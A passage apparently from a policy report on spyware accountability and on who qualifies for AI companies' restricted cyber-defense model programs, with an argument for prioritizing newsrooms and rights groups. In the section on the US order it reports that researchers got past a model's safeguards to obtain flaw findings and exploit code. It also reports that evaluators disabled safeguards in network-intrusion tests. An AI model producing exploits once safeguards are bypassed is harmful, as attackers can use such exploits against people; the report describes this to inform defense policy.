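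Apple faced the same problem and dropped its lawsuit against NSO in 2024. A court can keep evidence from the public, but the accused company's lawyers normally have to see it to respond. The ruling therefore makes the injunction hard to enforce. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry", which is an overstatement, given that WhatsApp won the original case.

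Pegasus stayed on the market after the case. The Serbian student's phone was infected after the injunction, through iMessage, which the injunction doesn't cover. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that a group of American investors had bought a controlling stake in it. The judge reduced the damages about a week later, so the original $167 million award had not deterred the investors, though they may have expected the reduction.

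### Sanctions on Intellexa

The US Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and five companies in March 2024, and added more names in September. The sanctions froze any assets they held in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them.

*Markets matter* (2024), from the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. Sanctions lists name particular people and companies, and the people behind such a network can register a new company faster than the Treasury can investigate it.

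The security company Recorded Future saw activity on Predator's known servers drop after the exposures and sanctions of early 2024, but had found new ones by September. Someone tried to infect the lawyer in Pakistan with Predator in summer 2025. Charrier and colleagues write that Intellexa was still supplying "extremely capable spyware" to high-paying customers in late 2025. The sanctions didn't stop Intellexa's sales, though they may have raised its costs or driven away cautious customers.

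The wider market did not clearly shrink either. Google attributed more of the zero-days used in 2025 to spyware vendors and their customers than to state espionage groups, for the first time since it began counting. Attackers used 15 zero-days against mobile operating systems that year, compared with 9 in 2024 and 17 in 2023. Part of the increase came from attacks that needed more flaws and from investigators recovering more complete exploit chains, so attackers did not necessarily target more people.

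In December 2025 the Treasury removed Hamou and two other people from its sanctions list, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Such removals can be useful because they give people more reason to leave a sanctioned company. But the public can't easily check whether the separation is real, and Hamou was soon facing a verdict in Greece.

### The Greek convictions

In early 2026 a Greek court convicted Dilian, Hamou and two others over the use of Predator against 87 named victims. They received eight-year suspended sentences, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*. Criminal convictions of spyware executives are very rare, and the risk of prison could deter managers more than a fine their company can pay. Suspending the sentences weakens that deterrent, at least for now.

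The convictions also encouraged victims to seek damages. The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026) reports that eight of them sued in July for €1 million each. If they all won in full, Intellexa and the other defendants would owe €8 million. A single sale could cover twice that amount, since a leaked offer put the price of a Predator system for one customer at €16 million.

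No Greek official was among the four people convicted. The Greek government has denied using Predator, and prosecutors had shelved the part of the case concerning the authorities. Carassava (2026), in *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission*, reports that a victims' lawyer asked prosecutors in July to reopen it, citing an Israeli court filing in which Dilian said he had sold Predator to Greek authorities. The filing doesn't directly contradict his earlier statement that he never operated a system in Greece, because a customer could have operated it, but it makes the question of who that customer was harder to avoid.

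There is no sign yet that the verdict has changed what vendors sell or where they sell it. It may discourage them from setting up in Greece, but they can move to a country whose prosecutors are less interested in pursuing them.

### The Pall Mall code and government buyers

Britain and France lead the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks about the trade in hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice. More than 20 governments, including those of Greece and Italy, have endorsed the code, agreeing to set legal limits on their agencies' use of spyware, supervise that use independently and consider a vendor's record before buying. The code is voluntary and has no inspectors or penalties. Israel, home to several leading vendors, did not endorse it.

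No drop in sales or attacks can be traced to the code. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2025), the second edition of a project that maps spyware vendors, their suppliers and their investors, appeared five months later, but its data end in 2024, too early to show any effect of the code, the WhatsApp damages or the Greek verdict. It found that the number of known investors based in the United States had nearly tripled in a year, to 31, though some may have invested earlier without the researchers noticing. Even so, the US government was sanctioning vendors at the time, and the increase suggests that sanctions against a few companies had not made the industry unattractive to American investors.

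Governments also sustain the market as customers. Mexico's government disclosed that its agencies spent $61 million on Pegasus between 2011 and 2018, about 14 times what NSO owes WhatsApp. *Confirmed Historical Prices* also lists awards from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to Cellebrite, whose phone-unlocking tool Serbian police used on Slaviša Milanov's phone. Those awards rose from $4.95 million in 2021 to $11.11 million in 2025. Police have lawful uses for such tools, but the money also pays for research that benefits every customer.

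A large buyer could do more than most courts to reduce the supply of spyware by refusing to buy from companies whose spyware is found on journalists' phones. The United States came close to such a policy in 2023, when an executive order barred agencies from using commercial spyware that posed security risks or that foreign governments had used against activists. In 2024, officials paused a $2 million ICE contract with Paragon to check whether it complied with the order. The contract resumed in August 2025, less than three months after Citizen Lab confirmed that Paragon's spyware had infected journalists' phones in Europe.

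## What AI companies' cyber defense programs offer and who qualifies

Mozilla found hundreds of flaws in Firefox using Mythos, a model that was not available to the public at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest cyber capabilities because criminals could use the same models to find flaws that software makers do. Each company runs a trusted access program that gives vetted defenders capabilities unavailable to other users.

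Small nonprofits can now apply for the lower tiers of both programs, but the largest offers of free access go first to organizations that run essential services or maintain very widely used code.

### What the public models block

Anyone with a Claude account can ask it to review code, patch a known flaw or sort security alerts. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests for signs of danger, may block other security work, such as analyzing malware or testing whether an exploit works. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

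Trusted access programs reduce how often classifiers block requests from people whose identity and work the AI company has checked. Without that check, a classifier has little to distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones. A helpline analyst might paste in code from a dissident's computer and ask what it does, and a criminal who has stolen someone else's malware might ask the same question.

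Anthropic released version 5 of its strongest model under two names. Fable 5 had strict classifiers and was publicly available, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to approved users.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organizations an early version of Mythos to search their own code for flaws. The organizations included Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). About 150 more joined in June, many from industries such as power, water and healthcare. The new members are based in more than 15 countries, and Free Press Journal lists Germany, India and Japan among them.

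According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners must be organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and they must meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Red Hot Cyber reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in Claude credits to the project, which lowers the cost for partners.

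A newsroom with 300 confidential sources is far below the 100 million figure, however much a breach would hurt those sources. A nonprofit can qualify if it maintains code that many other organizations depend on. High-risk groups mostly benefit indirectly, through software updates from partners such as Apple.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Since October 2026, a much wider range of defenders has been able to apply for access to Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program. The program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

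| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, building exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
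| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | 25 | None |

Most groups that protect civil society would want Defense Access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. Nonprofits go through the same verification as businesses.

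Applicants must already use a second login factor. From December 15, 2026, that factor must resist phishing, as a security key does. The program will also stop accepting long-lived API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. A newsroom whose staff all have security keys can meet the login rule without buying anything.

Members of Anthropic's program need a paid Claude plan, although an earlier version of the rules described the program as free. Members on Pro, one of the individual plans, also have to buy extra credits to use Mythos. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

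The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible reasons for refusal, including the laws where an organization operates and the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over its access. A rights group faces that risk if it has an office in a country where police raid such offices, so the groups in the most danger may have the hardest time qualifying.

Members may use the program only on their own code and systems unless Anthropic gives them a second approval. One kind of approval covers a "managed service", in which the member's staff run the model, review its work, and give the client only the finished result. Another covers a product that gives clients specific results without letting them prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this outputs-only access is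 much safer than direct access, because a user who can receive only a patch or an alert cannot ask for an exploit.

### Code scans and open-source credits

Anthropic's Claude Security searches customers' code for flaws and has been able to run on the Mythos model since August 2026. A customer selects some of its own code to scan. For each flaw found, the customer receives a severity rating, a measure of the model's confidence and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. The service is for organizations on the Claude Enterprise plan, and Anthropic charges for scans as ordinary usage.

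These scans won't help much with the attacks that exiled reporters fear most. They can find a flaw in software that a newsroom wrote itself, but not spyware on its editor's phone or an old recovery address on an email account.

In August, Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits go to organizations that help maintainers patch widely used projects, automate that work or redesign software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic said it would start with a small number of larger grants. It had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations. Direct donations can pay for things that credits can't, such as a maintainer's salary, which some overstretched projects may need more than another scan.

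### OpenAI's Daybreak

In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber and offered $10 million in credits to security teams. It now runs the program as Daybreak Access, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds specialized cyber models, which approved organizations can use to build exploits and carry out authorized test attacks. The newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval.

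In its overview of the program, OpenAI lists fewer refusals for Blue members on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. A small organization in Blue therefore has to choose between a newer model with the standard restrictions and an older one with fewer. Anthropic's lowest tier has no such split between newer and older models.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key; a passkey stored on a phone is not enough. They must also turn on a setting that disables password login and ordinary email recovery. Someone who then loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good, so a reporter whose bag could be searched at a border should leave a spare key with someone she trusts.

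Organizations applying to OpenAI's Daybreak describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI says in its troubleshooting guide that Daybreak isn't available in every region and that its support staff can't overrule a failed verification. The guide doesn't list the excluded regions, so some applicants may not learn that theirs is excluded until they apply.

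### The $1 billion commitment

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a far larger offer in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), committing $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support. It aimed for recipients to use the money within six months, or by early March 2027. The offer starts in the United States and gives priority to water systems, electric grids, local governments and community banks, but OpenAI also names nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

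Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products. The sum is almost 290 times what the Common Good Cyber Fund offered in its 2026 call, but a helpline can't use credit to replace the trainers it lost in the 2025 aid cuts. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* makes a similar point about the main recipients, many of which need more skilled workers.

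OpenAI set out its priorities in April in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It plans to favor companies whose defensive work protects thousands or millions of other people, and to reach small hospitals and utilities through intermediaries that already serve them. The same approach could work for newsrooms and rights groups, but the plan doesn't mention them.

Daybreak's first known expansion abroad was to the Ukrainian government. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids* that Ukrainian officials will use the models to defend critical infrastructure, with more than $1 billion in subsidized usage. This is probably the $1 billion OpenAI had already committed, since it had described that commitment as global. Nonprofits elsewhere can apply through a short form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which does not guarantee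 funding or give a date for a decision.

### Police and military users

OpenAI said in September that 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, including law enforcement and defense organizations. It didn't name those agencies or their countries. This may trouble groups whose main adversary is a police force. Serbian police used a commercial unlocking tool on Slaviša Milanov's phone, and activists have reason to ask whether an agency like that could use an AI model to break into phones without such a tool.

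Membership alone doesn't show that an agency is doing this. Police forces have networks and case files to protect, and OpenAI limits Daybreak to defensive work on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to examine. But Red members can build exploits, and outsiders can't check how they use them. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention warrants, so police could argue that a court order counts as permission to break into a suspect's phone, even though that isn't defensive work.

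Some groups may also worry about giving passports and an account of their security work to a company that has police among its customers. Nothing suggests that those customers can see other members' applications, but a dissident group may still decide that the benefit isn't worth the risk.

Anthropic says it is more cautious with organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. But it doesn't exclude governments, whose own testing teams can apply for Red Team Access. A group that refuses to share a supplier with any government would have to avoid both companies.

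### Google and Microsoft

Customers who use Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud services can join the Cyber Verification Program after linking their cloud accounts. Anthropic still vets them, so this route is no easier than applying directly.

In April 2025, Google made Sec-Gemini, an experimental model for analyzing threats, available free for research to selected organizations, including NGOs. Microsoft opened its AccountGuard service to human rights groups in 2020. AccountGuard warns members when state hackers attack their accounts. It doesn't give them a model to use, but members can benefit without a security expert.

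### The US order that cut off access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those on its staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order applied both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone that day.

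The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested other models, including much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. This account comes from Anthropic, which has a lot to lose from the order, but the company said in its first statement that the government's letter gave no details of the concern.

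On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them US organizations (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its partners abroad. A day later the company announced that both models were available again. By then it had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

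*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also faced pressure and was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Choosing a different American company would therefore not necessarily protect a foreign group from another such order.

A helpline in Tunis that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it for almost three weeks without warning, perhaps in the middle of a case. The damage would have been smaller if its staff had also tested their work on an older Claude model, because the order didn't affect older models. An exiled reporter living in New York on a foreign passport would have lost access just as a colleague in Berlin would, because the order was based on nationality rather than location.

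Another order could affect foreigners more selectively than the one in June, when Americans lost access too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Anthropic now checks identity documents for individual members of its program, so it could probably cut off many of the foreigners among them without cutting off the Americans. Large US customers would then have less reason to want a quick solution than they had in June, and the people who lost access might wait longer to get it back.

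### Three imagined applicants

The companies decide each application individually, so the table gives only the likely results under their published rules.

| Offer | Exiled newsroom in Berlin | Forensic helpline | Volunteers who maintain a secure messaging tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | No | No | Only if a very large number of people depend on their code |
| Defense Access | Possible, but a weak case | Likely, with a second approval for casework | Likely |
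| Mythos code scans | Only with an Enterprise plan and its own code | Only with an Enterprise plan and its own code | Only with an Enterprise plan |
| Anthropic's open-source credits | No | No | Possibly, through an organization that supports them |
| Daybreak Blue | Possible, but a weak case | Likely for its own systems; unclear for casework | Likely |
| OpenAI's subsidized credits | Can apply, but US organizations come first | Can apply, but US organizations come first | Can apply, but US organizations come first |

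The newsroom has twelve employees and is a registered German nonprofit, so it can supply a registration number and an address. Glasswing already has members in Germany, which suggests that the location isn't a problem. The newsroom would have more trouble explaining what it would do with the access. Defense Access is for security teams and other employees who regularly do security work, and the newsroom has at most a web producer who looks after the accounts. The public models already answer most of the producer's questions, such as what a login alert means.

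If the newsroom still wants to apply through Claude's Team plan, approval would cover every user, including its correspondent back home. Police who detained the correspondent could then force their way into an account with reduced safeguards. The web producer could instead apply for individual access, which covers only one person. An exile whose government has canceled her passport could use a German driver's license as identification.

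The helpline has a much stronger case. Both Defense Access and Daybreak Blue permit malware analysis, which helplines do regularly. *New Windows malware targets Azerbaijani civil society* (Barrueto, Bennani and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation that Access Now's helpline carried out with Citizen Lab and FixProject. Attackers had used phishing to send previously unknown spyware to relatives and colleagues of imprisoned Azerbaijani dissidents.

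But the devices in such cases belong to other people, and Anthropic's basic approval covers only a member's own systems. Outside work needs a second approval, whose rules refer to customers, and it isn't clear that this includes activists who get free help. The helpline should apply for it anyway, because Anthropic can remove members who serve customers without it, and a decision takes only about a week. The managed service rules fit the way helplines already work, since an examiner would run the model, check its findings and send the activist a finished report.

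OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to a helpline. They allow members to analyze systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which a helpline gets from each person it helps. But they also forbid using Daybreak for customers or other outside users. OpenAI has a separate partner program for managed services, in which trained staff operate the model and customers receive the result. A helpline should ask OpenAI in writing which rule covers its casework before it analyzes anyone's files.

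A helpline with staff in several countries also has to check whether Daybreak is available in each one. These questions are hypothetical for Access Now because its policy forbids staff from using AI on private requests. Another helpline could allow this, but it would first have to decide whether it can accept the data retention that Anthropic normally requires.

The volunteers fit the rules best. Both companies say they want to help open-source maintainers, and the volunteers would not need a second approval because they would be examining their own code. They could use Defense Access to find out which reported flaws are real and which to fix first.

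If the volunteers' tool has two million users, it would normally be too small for Glasswing, since Anthropic's estimate for most partners is 100 million people. But if larger apps have copied the tool's encryption code, an attack on that code could affect far more people than the tool's own users, and the volunteers should include that larger number in their application. They could also consider Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits find and fix flaws in open-source software. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists it as part of the original Daybreak program.

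Identity checks may cause more trouble than the selection rules for people who build tools for dissidents, because they sometimes work under false names, even with each other. One volunteer could verify her identity, run the model and share the resulting patches with the rest. She would then be the only member whose identity documents an American company holds, but the project would lose access to the model if she left.

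### Who has been admitted

As of early December 2026, no newsroom, human rights group or nonprofit helpline appears to have publicly joined any of these programs. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, April 2026) lists 17 participants in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Eight are banks or investment firms, and the rest are technology and security companies.

Two of the 17, iVerify and Cloudflare, protect high-risk groups. The announcement gives only their names, so it is not evidence that they have used the models to help an activist. Cloudflare also has many larger customers to protect.

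The lack of a publicly known member is weak evidence that none exists. The 17 names are less than 1% of the 2,000 organizations and workspaces that OpenAI counted five months later. An accepted rights group might also stay quiet to avoid revealing to its adversaries what tools it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI could resolve the question without naming any group by publishing how many nonprofits have applied and how many they have accepted.

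## Whether high-risk groups should have priority

Anthropic reserves Project Glasswing for organizations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and OpenAI's $1 billion offer starts with water systems and power grids. Both companies are ranking which defenders to help first, and newsrooms and rights groups are near the bottom. Whether these groups should rank higher depends on what the ranking should measure and whether they could use the help they would get.

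### Differential access

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, introduced the term "differential access" for a policy of shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The policy aims both to keep dangerous models away from criminals and to get useful models to defenders who would otherwise adopt them late or not at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defenders are at a disadvantage in adopting AI tools because critical sectors need reliable tools and there are no standard methods for checking their quality, while attackers can use whatever works.

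IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes three approaches, which get stricter as models get more dangerous. Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities, which a developer can release openly or subsidize for selected defenders. Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities and uses tiers, so applicants have to prove more about themselves to get more access. Deny by Default is for models that could, for example, give a small criminal gang the abilities of a state hacking unit. Only a handful of defenders would use such a model, though its owner could still run test attacks for other organizations and tell them what to fix. The trusted access programs at Anthropic and OpenAI are versions of Manage Access.

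IAPS suggests that developers choose which defenders get access to a model by considering how much other people depend on an organization and whether it can use the model securely. Apple does well on both criteria, while a small newsroom does badly. Many water utilities are essential but have nobody who could run the model, so they need practical help as well as access.

The capability should also suit the defender's role. People who write code gain most from a model that finds flaws in it. A team that investigates break-ins benefits more from a model that recognizes malware. The only IT person in a small office may mostly need help running the security tools the office already has.

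Ee and Kraprayoon (*Beyond Glasswing*, 2026), who both worked on the 2025 proposal, criticize AI companies for restricting access without a concrete plan for turning it into protection for the organizations that need it most. They suggest two ways to decide who gets help first. One is to rank by reach, which favors companies that protect many customers at once, such as cloud providers. The other is to rank by consequence, which favors organizations where a break-in would do the most damage, such as energy, water and transport operators and parts of the defense industry.

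High-risk groups rank low whether priority depends on how many others benefit or on whether a break-in would disrupt essential services. When a security provider improves its tools, all its clients benefit, but a newsroom's better defenses protect only the newsroom and the people it deals with. A break-in at a rights group also doesn't interrupt an essential service such as water. The neglected organizations that Ee and Kraprayoon have in mind are hospitals, utilities and port authorities.

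One of their criteria does favor high-risk groups, although they don't apply it that way. They want officials to consider how long a service would take to recover, since a well-protected power grid may be back in hours while a damaged water plant may take days. If the secret police learn the name of a group's source, the group can never make that name secret again.

Other proposals have similar priorities. The IAPS memo's examples of "strategic defenders" are infrastructure operators, technology suppliers and security specialists. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*, reports that more than 100 companies and organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter on cyber defense in August 2026. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks governments to give defensive AI to hospitals,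 water utilities and local governments, and refers to everyone else as "other defenders". *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American policy institute CSIS, concentrates on open-source projects, small businesses and utilities, but it would also have Congress fund repairs at "important not-for-profit entities". None of these documents discusses newsrooms or rights groups.

### A utility, a security provider and a newsroom

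All the figures in this example are invented. A water utility serves 500,000 people. A security provider has 2,000 clients, each with records on 500 people, so a break-in at the provider could expose a million people. An exiled newsroom has 300 confidential sources.

Severity is measured in days without running water. An attack on the utility scores 3 per customer, for a three-day outage. A leaked record scores 1, for the trouble of dealing with it. An exposed source scores 200 on average, because most would suffer nothing but a few would go to prison.

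| | Water utility | Security provider | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected by a serious break-in | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| Chance of a serious break-in in a year | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Severity for each person | 3 | 1 | 200 |
| Expected harm for each person (chance × severity) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 40 |
| Expected harm in total | 30,000 | 50,000 | 12,000 |

The provider ranks first by number of people affected, followed by the utility and, far behind, the newsroom. The newsroom ranks first by expected harm per person (likelihood times severity), because each of its sources faces more than 600 times the expected harm that a utility customer does. The newsroom is last again by total expected harm, though by a much smaller margin.

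Whom to protect first depends on a value judgment about whether many small harms can outweigh a few grave ones. Those who think they can't will protect the 300 sources first, however many people would have to deal with leaked records, while anyone who thinks they can will add up the harms and start with the provider.

Even people who rank organizations by total harm could put the newsroom first. Its total exceeds the utility's if the severity for each source is above 500, and the provider's if it is above about 833. The table's figure of 200 would be about right if one exposed source in 50 went to prison for five years and a day in prison were as bad as five and a half days without running water. If one source in ten went to prison, the severity would be about 1,000 and the newsroom would rank first by total harm as well. An AI company can't know that proportion for a particular newsroom,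 but the newsroom's editor may be able to estimate it.

The example leaves out some of the worst possibilities for the utility, such as poisoned water, which would raise its total. It also measures only the harm at stake, while a sensible ranking would consider how much of that harm the available help could prevent. That help could prevent much less of the harm to newsrooms.

### The open letter from civil society

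The main public case for giving civil society more protection is a 2026 open letter, *Racing the Cyber Clock*, which Protect.ngo published with the International Civil Society Centre, a body that supports international charities. The full text, in the Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders*, warns that defenders have a "Mythos Window" of 6 to 12 months in which they have an advantage because models like Mythos are not yet widely available, and that criminals will have these models afterward.

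The signatories make four demands. They want donors to fund security as a core part of running an organization, not as overhead. They ask donors and technology companies to help nonprofits train staff, test their defenses and adopt AI safely. They want investment in shared services, including groups such as NGO-ISAC that circulate warnings, and AI tools that no single nonprofit could afford. Finally, they want governments and companies to include civil society when they exchange threat information, hold crisis exercises and respond to attacks. None of the four demands is for individual nonprofits to get their own access to a model like Mythos.

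The letter also distinguishes between helping nonprofits use AI and protecting them from attacks that use it. Anthropic's $150 million Claude Corps program, for example, will place 1,000 fellows with American nonprofits for a year to help them use AI (Fortune, 2026). The $150 million is more than 40 times what the Common Good Cyber Fund offered in its 2026 call. Learning to draft grant applications with Claude doesn't make a charity harder to break into, and the charity may become less secure if its staff start pasting client records into unapproved AI tools. A fellow could spend some of the year on security, but that isn't the program's stated purpose.

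### Whether there is a window

The letter's estimate of the window was reasonable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best model anyone can download, GLM-5.3, scores about where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual delay at about eight months. Anthropic gave its first partners Mythos in April 2026, so comparable open models would be expected between October and December. The window was therefore probably closing or closed by early December, although an index of test scores can't show that an open model matches Mythos at every task.

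Events in October fit that timing. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people began calling "Black October", and ARTEX was spreading at the same time. Lambert also sees the strain on security responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to fix the flaws.

Leading models have since become more capable. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in every completed run, the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger defenses than the one Mythos defeated in April. The testers had not planted a way in, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results. If open models continue to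 trail the leading ones by six or seven months, attackers could have open models this capable by about the middle of 2027.

Defenders therefore seem to get a new lead of around half a year with each generation of models, if they have access to the new models. This weakens the letter's claim that the next few months are decisive but strengthens the case for a permanent arrangement, since a group that gets help once will fall behind again. The length of the lead also affects which kinds of help are practical, because a software company can issue a patch within days, while a grant program may need six months just to choose its recipients.

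### Why these groups in particular

Banks and hospitals face the same window of vulnerability, so it isn't a reason to give civil society organizations priority over them. The stronger reasons concern how a break-in harms people and who else might prevent it.

Protect.ngo's director told Xarxanet that leaked personal data puts refugees and activists in physical danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes one comment that attacks on civil society tend to do more harm than attacks on other organizations because civil society groups gather data from the world's most vulnerable people. The comment is not a survey finding, and nobody appears to have measured the difference in harm.

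High-risk groups also have few other sources of protection. Ee and Kraprayoon say that security companies have little incentive to make products for under-resourced organizations such as hospitals and utilities, because that market is small and fragmented. The market for protecting exiled newsrooms must be even smaller. A water utility can at least turn to its government for help, but an exiled newsroom may be under attack from the government it fled. The same help from an AI company may therefore make a bigger difference to the newsroom than to the utility.

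Better defenses at banks and utilities could also put civil society organizations at greater risk, because criminals may turn to organizations whose defenses have not improved. State hacking units would not be diverted in this way, because they choose targets for the information those targets hold.

These reasons apply to a small number of groups, but the letter was written on behalf of "thousands of nonprofits". Most of its 45 signatories work in aid, development, volunteering or security, and none appears to run a newsroom. In Britain alone, about 57,000 charities suffered a breach or attack in a single year, so giving them all priority would mean little. The case for priority is much stronger for groups whose records could get someone jailed or killed, including a women's shelter that no government has heard of.

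### Objections

#### Most groups write no software

The new models are best known for finding flaws in code, and a typical newsroom has no code of its own. A utility or security provider is also more likely than a newsroom to have someone who can act on the results. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national access to AI, says that under-resourced organizations face stronger attackers but cannot "absorb AI defences".

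In the example above, suppose that a model lowers the security provider's chance of a break-in by 20%, because the provider's own software runs on all its clients' computers, but lowers the newsroom's by only 1%. Giving the provider access then prevents 10,000 units of expected harm a year, while giving the newsroom access prevents 120. A part-time specialist who halved the newsroom's risk by closing old accounts and setting up security keys would prevent 6,000 units, 50 times as much as the model would there. The kind of help the newsroom gets may therefore matter more than its place in the ranking.

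Models can do other security work, such as examining a suspicious attachment or looking for weak settings. But *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) points out that AI works best for organizations that already have good records of their devices and accounts, and that it amplifies weaknesses as well as strengths. A newsroom that doesn't know who can still log in to its shared folders needs to find out first, which it can do with a public model or a spreadsheet. The objection is therefore right about most groups, but not about the few that build secure messaging or publishing tools.

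#### Patches help more

One patch from Apple protects more dissidents than any assistance program could reach. Access to a model would not have helped the journalists in the Paragon case, because they couldn't have changed Apple's code.

Patches have limits too. They don't protect against fake login pages, and they often do little to protect a phone left at a police station. Attackers gained access in these ways in two of the six cases compared earlier. Patches also don't reach phones that no longer get updates.

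A better reply is that helping high-risk groups can lead to patches that protect many other people. Spyware vendors save their best exploits for people such as activists and reporters, so investigators who examine these people's phones sometimes find flaws that nobody else has seen. Other flaws remain unidentified, including the one used against Al Jazeera. If AI helped a forensic laboratory recover such an exploit and report it, the resulting patch could protect hundreds of millions of phones. A small laboratory can therefore have the reach that Ee and Kraprayoon want to reward.

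#### The same help might save more lives elsewhere

An attack on a hospital can delay treatment for hundreds of patients in one day. If a place in a program can go to either a hospital or a newsroom, the hospital has a strong claim, particularly since a model would help the newsroom very little.

But model access is less scarce than hospital beds. OpenAI had 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in September, so including 50 helplines, forensic laboratories and similar bodies would add 2.5%. If each received $100,000 in credits, that would total $5 million, or 0.5% of the $1 billion commitment. Additions this small are very unlikely to leave any hospital without access or credits.

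The argument works for 50 intermediaries but not for 10,000 individual groups, because schools, food banks and small towns could each make the same argument for their own half a percent. It also doesn't work for skilled people, because an engineer who spends a week setting up a helpline's systems can't spend that week at a hospital.

#### Someone must decide which groups are legitimate

A company that gives priority to rights groups has to decide which organizations qualify. Official registration is a poor test, since some governments refuse to register their critics or call them terrorists. But without any test, a security service could get priority by setting up a fake charity. A company that accepts one side's activists in a civil conflict but not the other's has made a political choice, whatever its reasons.

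At present a few American companies make these choices, and the US government can overrule them. The British policy institute Chatham House warned in June 2026 that most of the world had no access to the new models and could become dependent on US firms for security (*In the face of growing AI cyber threats*). Access has widened since then, but a Palestinian or Iranian rights group may still doubt that an American company will judge it fairly, or that the US government will allow the company to do so.

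The objection is less serious when mistakes do little damage. A fake charity could attack people if it got unrestricted use of a powerful model, but a patch for its own website would only make that website safer. Helplines and press freedom groups can also judge applicants better than an AI company can, because they know the people involved. But they would still have to decide whom to accept, and a helpline can overlook some groups, such as those that work in a language its staff don't speak.

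### Four forms of priority

Priority could mean giving high-risk groups direct access to a model, giving access to intermediaries that protect many groups, fixing the software these groups depend on before other software, or paying for staff. The table shows how well each option answers the objections.

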